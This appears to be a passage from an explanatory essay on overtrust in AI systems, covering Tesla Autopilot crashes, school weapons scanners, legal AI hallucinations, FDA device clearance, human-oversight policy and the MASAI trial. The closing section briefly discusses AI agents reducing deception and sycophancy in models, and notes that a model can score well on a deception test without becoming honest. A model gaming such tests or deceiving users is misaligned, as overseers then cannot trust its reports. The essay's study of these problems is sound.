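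The result is promising for the combined warning, but it doesn't show that correcting physicians' beliefs about ChatGPT caused the improvement. The traffic lights told physicians which recommendations to doubt, which could account for all of it. They may also work less well in practice, because other LLMs can probably spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they are prone to make themselves. A trial that gave all physicians the same recommendations and varied only the accuracy figure they saw would test the effect of belief directly. Lijo's experiment with stated error rates had that design, but its reviewer was an AI model.

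## What do driving, security screening and legal work show?

In all three fields, people based safety decisions on claims that the AI systems did not live up to. Driving research also includes a kind of experiment that medicine lacks, in which everyone gets the same system but some people are given more reason to trust it. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a German simulator study in which introductory material either raised or lowered drivers' trust in an automated car. Drivers in the high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash.

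Drivers of that simulated car were allowed to look away from the road until it signaled them to take over. Most cars with automated steering require drivers to watch the road the whole time, and drivers who think they may look away can cause a fatal crash.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot adjusts the car's speed to traffic and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's more advanced product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also follows a route and changes lanes. Engineers class both as Level 2, meaning the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must always watch the road. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). But Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel.

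A driving system's name alone can mislead people about what it can do. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Yet one of the others, Cadillac's Super Cruise, was designed for hands-free driving in the right conditions, and Autopilot was not.

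Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners, a reasonable objection to a survey of the general public, but owners also expected too much. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42% of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The systems' names therefore can't fully explain the overestimates. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may make a car seem self-driving whatever the system is called.

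Singer and Jenness tested branding in a randomised experiment. Participants learned to use the same Cadillac system, but some knew it as "AutonoDrive", with materials that stressed its abilities, and others as "DriveAssist", with materials that stressed its limits. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information. According to Fortune (2020), 42% of the AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system could do, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name contributed.

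Nearly all the participants understood that they had to pay constant attention. Their mistakes were about what the car would do, such as whether it would prevent a collision. A warning to watch the road therefore doesn't correct these mistakes, which make watching seem unnecessary. About 35 minutes of motorway driving didn't reliably correct them either. The differences between the groups often remained, and some participants became more confident that the car could handle situations beyond its abilities.

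### What drivers did on the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Thirteen of these collisions killed a total of 14 people.

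NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal collisions. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

These drivers had passed the car's attention checks, so Tesla had relied on human supervision without ensuring that it happened. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver made a correction, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

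The evidence for inattention is strong, but the evidence about what drivers expected is indirect. Investigators measured only drivers' behavior, and a driver who looks at a phone may still know that the car can fail. The review also doesn't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of the crashes that US police record set off an airbag.

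### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026).

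McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much (Fortune, 2025). His testimony is unusually direct evidence that an overestimate contributed to a death, although as the driver he had an obvious motive to share the blame.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In a statement quoted in Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), the company said he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. If true, this is a good answer to the claim that Autopilot should have stopped the car, but a weaker answer to the families' other claim, that deceptive marketing made Autopilot seem more capable than it was. A driver who expected less of the car might not have looked down.

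A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

Other crashes raise the same dispute about the cause. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records that list one of the two systems as engaged. Redactions limit what the public can learn from these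 records, and a system can be engaged in a crash without having caused it.

### Corrections, and Full Self-Driving in 2026

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make Autopilot's warnings to drivers more effective. Four months later, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's marketing terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had already renamed the latter "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV gave it 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in time to avoid the suspension. Tesla has also sued to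 overturn the ruling, calling it baseless and arguing that the DMV never proved that the terms misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

A lawsuit by California buyers over Tesla's self-driving claims also concerns what consumers saw and believed. In October 2026, an appeals court ruled that the buyers could not sue as a group, because what each had seen before buying raised too many individual questions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the advertising was false.

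*Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) describes a 1,000-mile test by AMCI Testing, an independent evaluator. AMCI found that FSD's control of the car had improved dramatically, but also that smooth driving made people less vigilant, so they missed sudden errors.

A better system can therefore be more dangerous if people watch it less. As an invented example, suppose FSD makes two serious errors per 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, so 0.02 get through. If the software improves to one error per 1,000 miles but drivers now catch only 90%, 0.1 get through, which is five times as many. A large enough improvement would outweigh the loss of attention, but a manufacturer can't work out the safety of a supervised system from the software's error rate alone.

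NHTSA is still investigating FSD. According to Xinhua (2026), one investigation began in October 2025 with 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that another investigation, into poor visibility, covered about 3.2 million cars by March 2026. NHTSA had found that the software failed to warn drivers when glare or fog blinded the cameras, which is when they most need a warning, although it had linked only nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

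Tesla's strongest defence of FSD would be evidence that supervised cars crash less, whatever drivers believe. Its chief financial officer has reportedly called a car using FSD ten times safer than one driven by a person. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, make several objections to Tesla's statistics:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
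- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

The first choice could make one of two identical fleets look safer. If each had 100 towed cars, and airbags deployed in 60 of them, the fleet judged by airbag deployments would appear to have 40% fewer crashes. The objections show that Tesla's figures don't support its claim, but they don't show that FSD is less safe than a human driver. Outsiders can't calculate the true crash rate from NHTSA's crash reports, because the agency doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence about FSD, says that the company's statistical comparisons are observational and should not be read as causal estimates.

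### Driverless services

None of this evidence applies directly to cars without drivers. FSD (Supervised) was still Level 2 in August 2026, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and operate without a human driver within mapped areas, according to TechSpot. Waymo has published much better safety data. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact reduction is uncertain, but someone who judged Waymo by Autopilot's record would probably underestimate its safety.

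Tesla now has a driverless car too, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards. Waymo's results are no evidence of the Cybercab's safety, and crashes by inattentive Autopilot users are little evidence against it.

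### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects, so that people don't have to empty their bags. In November 2024, when hundreds of schools were using the scanners, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items.

The BBC had earlier obtained the results of tests by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. The scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25% to 61%, but even 25% is incompatible with a claim to detect all weapons. This result applies only to knives, and the scanner may do much better with guns, which usually contain more metal.

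Harmless objects also set the scanners off. When New York police tried them in subway stations in 2024, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 9% of the alarms were therefore correct (the PPV). That doesn't prove the scanners are bad, because so few passengers carry weapons. Schools most need to know how many weapons the scanners miss, and the pilot could not show that.

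The school district in Utica, New York, spent about $3.7 million on Evolv's scanners. On 31 October 2022, a student carried a knife past the scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. The victim survived. The district later replaced the scanners at that school with metal detectors.

The scanner missed the knife, but a different purchase might not have prevented the attack. A conventional metal detector might have caught the knife, or the attacker might have brought it in another way. The district's decision was still bad if the district believed the scanners would reliably find knives, because it then had no reason to add another check for them.

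Evolv's settlement with the FTC barred the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology. The FTC did challenge Evolv's advertising, but its central allegation was that the scanners did not perform as advertised.

### Legal research tools

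LLMs sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and reference numbers. Legal publishers tried to solve this with tools that search a database of real cases and then write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested AI legal research tools with about 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or unsupported answers more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so about a third of the time. The rate for GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, was 43%. The specialised tools did better than GPT-4, but a lawyer who took their advertising to mean that the answers were reliable would have been badly wrong.

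The publishers had some grounds for complaint. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real case that didn't support its claim. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations led to real documents, so the promise and the measurement could both be correct. Some questions contained deliberate traps, such as a false assumption about the law, so the error rate in ordinary work may have been lower. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy.

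These figures date from 2024, and later tools have performed better against lawyers. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test doesn't measure how much their products have improved. It does suggest that by late 2025 a lawyer who refused to use AI for research might have been making a bigger mistake than one who relied on it.

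Courts have nevertheless seen a growing number of invented citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases made up by ChatGPT. He told the court that he hadn't realised it could invent them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material, and new ones were appearing daily, so the total must be considerably higher now. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings use AI.

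Many of these filings came from people without lawyers, and where the source is known it is often a general chatbot, so the advertising of specialised tools should not be blamed for most of them. The cause is harder to settle in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California in which lawyers used Google's Gemini as well as two Thomson Reuters products. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The court ordered the lawyers' firms to pay about $31,000, but its order did not establish which tool had produced which error.

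### Who finds the errors, and who bears the harm

An invented citation is the easiest of these errors to catch. Anyone can look up a case in a minute or two, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so. In *Lacey*, the brief nearly persuaded the judicial officer, until he looked up the cases himself. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot, because someone has to read it. That makes the errors Magesh and colleagues found in specialised tools less embarrassing than invented cases but more likely to go unnoticed.

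A school seldom learns that its scanner missed a weapon unless somebody later finds or uses the weapon, but staff see false alarms every morning. Staff who judge the scanner by what they see will therefore notice that it stops too many laptops long before they notice that it lets knives through, and they may respond by making it less sensitive.

Drivers get plenty of feedback, but nearly all of it is reassuring. If a car needed the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, someone who drove 20 miles a day would wait 50 days on average for the first such event, which might be a crash. Singer and Jenness cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which drivers tended to forget the limitations they had learned in training unless they encountered them on the road.

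The three fields also differ in who is harmed. Lawyers who file invented cases risk fines and damage to their reputations, so they have a reason to check, though their clients may suffer too. In Utica, officials chose the scanner and a student was stabbed. A Tesla driver who looks away risks their own life, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had no say in how closely McGee watched the road. Correcting the driver's belief would help protect such bystanders, but the driver would still have less reason to pay attention than the bystanders would want.

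## How do regulators, hospitals and AI developers decide how much checking AI needs?

Regulators, hospitals and AI developers rarely base the amount of checking on a measured error rate. US regulators usually ask whether a new medical device is equivalent to one already on sale. Many hospitals use predictive models that they haven't tested on their own patients. European law will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. These approaches take less work than measuring error rates and are sometimes good enough, but an overestimate of the system or of the person checking it can go unnoticed.

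### What 510(k) clearance requires

Most AI medical devices in the US have 510(k) clearance, which means the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found them substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023) describes the steps. The agency first checks that the two devices have the same intended use, then compares how they work. If the new device works differently, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

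The maker often doesn't have to run a clinical study. The draft describes four situations in which the FDA may need clinical data, for example when laboratory tests can't show whether the devices are equivalent. If laboratory data are enough, the FDA can't ask for more, because the law requires it to use the least burdensome route. Even when the FDA wants clinical data, a maker can sometimes supply existing medical records or published studies of a similar device. The predicate may also have reached the market through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that was never tested in a clinical trial.

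The FDA's review still finds problems in companies' applications. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the agency refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k). The FDA had looked back at every clearance it had granted over several years for one type of image-reading software, and it had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market, so a company's earlier clearance is little evidence of how well it has tested its next device.

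Clearance therefore means that the FDA has compared the device with an older one and found no reason to think it is worse. A hospital can't conclude from clearance that patients do better with the device than without it.

### How many devices have trials behind them

A census published in August 2026 suggests that very few AI devices have evidence of that kind. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three (0.2%) had trials that measured what happened to patients, such as whether they died or returned to hospital.

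The census almost certainly missed some trials. The researchers looked for trials by searching the FDA's public summaries of each device for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. The search would miss any trial that started after clearance or whose number the maker left out of the summary.

The large Swedish mammography trial MASAI is a good test of the method. It is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the software it used, Transpara, is on the US market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a later version than the one in the trial as FDA-cleared. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI's early results in their introduction, but the trial is probably not among their 34. MASAI recruited women only in Sweden, and their breakdown shows no trial that took place in a single country other than the US. One of the 34 has an unknown location, but it is unlikely to be MASAI, whose sites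 are well documented.

Companies update software faster than researchers can finish a study, as Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves point out. If the trial was left out because it tested an older version of Transpara, the same rule would exclude a great many other trials.

The census probably omits other trials besides MASAI. It links three of 1,059 radiology devices to trials, while Stanford HAI counts 536 papers in 2025 that reported prospective trials of AI for medical imaging. Many of those papers must concern research models or products that aren't sold in the US, but together with papers from earlier years they probably cover more than three authorised devices. The census also has a smaller error in the other direction, since four of the 34 trials it lists as prospective used a retrospective design.

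The figure of three devices with patient outcomes may be more reliable. MASAI's main result was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would probably have counted as a measure of accuracy in the census. But any trial the search missed could have measured patient outcomes, so three is a minimum.

Makers probably tested at least some of the other 1,354 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reports of a clinical performance study for half of the devices it examined, and explicit statements that no such study had been done for another quarter. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Most were retrospective, which usually means that researchers ran the software on existing records or images. A retrospective study can show that a device reads scans accurately. That may be all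 a hospital needs to know about software that only speeds up a measurement doctors already rely on, but it isn't enough for software that changes who gets treated.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that regulators require trials with at least 2,000 participants and patient outcomes after clearance. That would be an improvement for many devices, but 2,000 participants are too few for some of the most important ones. In the MASAI trial, fewer than two in every thousand women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, so a trial of 2,000 women would have seen about three such cancers. Even with almost 106,000 women, MASAI couldn't establish whether AI had reduced the number of these cancers.

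### What recalls can and can't show

If missing evidence makes devices less safe, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

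Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because nobody requires them, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". He may be right, but the study can't show it. The same analysis found that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, though a stock market listing can't directly cause a device to fail. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Their products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. The link between missing validation and recalls could be similarly indirect.

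*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Before any adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have been recalled as those with one.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
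| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of this gap disappeared in their full model. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the information was missing. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the differences between them. Missing information raised the recall rate by an estimated 39%, but the plausible range was from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. Ren and colleagues still list missing information among the most significant risk factors because they accepted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk, a looser standard than most medical studies use.

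Hardware may explain part of the original gap. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. If equipment makers also report fewer clinical studies, devices without studies will be recalled more often even if the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this.

Ren and colleagues' model could also have hidden a real effect. It pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms. It also adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after launch. If poor testing causes those problems, and they lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of poor testing's effect on recalls from the estimate.

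A recall is an imperfect sign of a bad device, because someone has to find the fault and act on it. A faulty device that nobody monitors won't be recalled. Accuracy studies also wouldn't have prevented every recall. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 73 had causes other than a wrong diagnosis or measurement, such as a loss of function or a physical hazard.

The two studies also used the same FDA list over nearly the same period, so the second is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be. Better testing would probably have prevented some recalls, but nobody knows how many. If the FDA began to require clinical studies for one category of device, researchers could compare that category's recalls with those of similar categories and get a much better estimate.

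### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots (FDA, 2026). Under its discussion paper, the FDA would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports the approach but warns that it could delay useful tools or discourage investment if badly calibrated.

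Both questions are relevant to whether a check is worthwhile. The seriousness of a wrong output is the harm *L* in the rule *d* × *e* × *L* > *c*. A device's independence affects *d*, the share of errors that somebody catches, because nobody reviews the output of a device that acts alone. Neither question covers *e*, the error rate. Two chatbots that advise patients on the same condition with the same independence would get the same rating, even if one is wrong 1% of the time and the other 10%. The FDA would still have to ask for performance data to tell them apart.

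### Which hospitals test their models

The FDA doesn't review every AI tool that hospitals use. Watson for Oncology, for example, had no FDA clearance. For tools the FDA hasn't reviewed, the hospital may be the first organisation other than the seller to check whether they work.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they had not tested on their own data.

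Hospitals were more likely to report local tests of their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models, Healthcare Dive reports. Independent hospitals that have thin margins and buy ready-made models are therefore the least likely to check them, though they probably have the most to learn from checking because they didn't help build them.

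Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were also more likely to have tested them than hospitals that used models for tasks such as outpatient follow-up. This makes sense if a missed emergency on the ward does more harm than a missed follow-up call. But a model used to choose which outpatients get extra care can do harm that is harder to see, because a patient it misses may never know.

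ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most had evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them once they were in use, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. The difference matters because a hospital that has tested one model out of ten can truthfully say it evaluates its AI. Three-quarters of hospitals also said several groups shared responsibility for evaluation. That could mean that more people look for problems, or that each group leaves the job to the others.

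Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were slower than other hospitals to adopt predictive AI, according to ASTP. This doesn't show that they test it less, but if they do, their slower adoption has so far limited the number of patients affected.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated with local data. A hospital could answer "most" after a careful study of thousands of patients or a quick look at a few dozen. The question is also becoming less relevant, because it covers only predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* analyzes the next survey, which hospitals answered between April and October 2025.

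A small hospital may not test a sepsis model because it has too few cases to measure the model's accuracy in a reasonable time. If the model's true sensitivity is about 60%, the hospital would need roughly 92 patients with sepsis to estimate it to within ten percentage points. If sepsis occurs in 4.1% of stays, as in the Michigan data on the second version of Epic's model, that means about 2,250 stays. A rural hospital with 1,000 stays a year would need more than two years to collect that data, and Epic might have changed the model by then. Such a hospital would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals or use their results than to test alone.

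### Requiring a human to oversee the system

Institutions often put a person in charge of a system instead of measuring how often it fails. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticised this habit in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, for example by banning solely automated decisions or requiring "meaningful" human involvement.

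Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and are bad at telling the two apart. The policies also do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes a flawed or controversial tool seem safe enough to adopt. If the tool later hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

The arithmetic of checking supports part of Green's argument, since a manager who overrates the reviewer may adopt an AI that isn't worth having. Tesla's attempt to blame the Florida crash on the driver alone also fits the argument, though Green doesn't use it as an example.

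Green's evidence is stronger on how poorly people oversee AI than on why agencies adopt it. Many experiments show that people miss an AI's errors, but a review of policies can't show whether agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't have promised to oversee it. Some might have bought the same tool and let it run unattended.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

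Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, a test that resembles the FDA's two questions. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

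These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses some of Green's criticism because it puts duties on the provider as well as the human overseer. But it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and the awareness of automation bias it calls for may not help much. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians even though they had been trained in how to judge LLMs.

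The FDA took a view close to Green's when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, which had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. According to Carey, the FDA replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. For instance, a doctor often can't tell whether the software is right about a suspicious mammogram without taking a tissue sample.

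### The case for human oversight

Overseers who miss many errors can still be useful. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI contradicted a physician's correct answer in 48 cases. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of them, while the AI alone would have been wrong in all 48. The physicians would still have scored higher overall by copying the AI, but the study used exam-style questions. On a ward, a doctor may know something that isn't in the patient's record.

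People also need someone who can reverse a decision. Michigan's fraud-detection algorithm did so much damage partly because its victims struggled to get the accusations withdrawn. An official with the power to cancel an accusation could have helped them, even if the official was no better than the algorithm at detecting fraud, because the victims could have explained the errors in the data.

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from the MASAI trial, which in effect tested how much human checking an AI needs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms into those needing two readers and those needing only one, and it highlighted suspicious areas. Interim results showed that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

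*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers were most concerned about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, because a rise would have meant that the lighter checking was missing cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

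The difference in interval cancers could be chance, because the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range only just meets the trial's requirement to rule out an increase of 20%. Gommers and colleagues showed that the AI group did about as well as the other group or better, which is what a health service needs to know before it reduces the number of readers. The result applies to one product in one country's screening programme, and a hospital with different software or less experienced radiologists can't assume it would do as well.

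MASAI's results are compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. If the AI misses few cancers, the programme can find more cancers overall even if readers are poor at catching its misses. A regulator who looked only at how well people catch the AI's errors would therefore reject an arrangement that works. But the regulator might not notice from the total alone that readers had become worse at working without AI.

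MASAI also provides the sort of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. It tested people and software together, the way health services would use them, before anyone made that arrangement standard. Green and the defenders of oversight disagree mainly about what to do when no such evidence exists. Green thinks the agency shouldn't use the tool. But if the existing service is very bad, waiting for a trial also does harm, and an imperfect tool with an imperfect overseer may be better in the meantime.

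### Can AI developers rely on AI for safety research?

AI developers have begun to use AI for safety research, and they have to decide how far to trust the results. Overestimating the AI's capability could be especially harmful here, because flawed safety research can lead to flawed safeguards on later systems.

AI does well at alignment research when a test can show whether an idea has succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

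AI agents can do useful safety research on tasks like these, which are also the easiest to check because a developer can measure the failure again on questions that the agents haven't seen. The results may not carry over to much larger models. A method can also lower a model's score on a test for deception without making the model more honest, so a developer would still have to look for deception that the test doesn't cover.

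Much of safety research has no such test. Somebody has to decide which projects are worth doing before seeing any results, and AI has been much weaker at this. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The experts' own judgement is far from certain, but the model had only about a third of their advantage over guessing.

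With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time. The best model scored at the edge of that range, so it isn't clear that it did better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that the models' judgement has got worse, but there is no sign that it has improved along with their other abilities. The experts' labels may also be wrong, so a model could in principle be right when it disagrees with them, and only the outcome of the research would show this.

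A developer who saw only the first of these studies might let AI agents both choose and carry out safety projects. The agents could then do excellent work on questions that don't matter much. It would be safer to let people choose the problems and give agents the ones with measurable results, at least until a larger test shows that models can judge proposals well.

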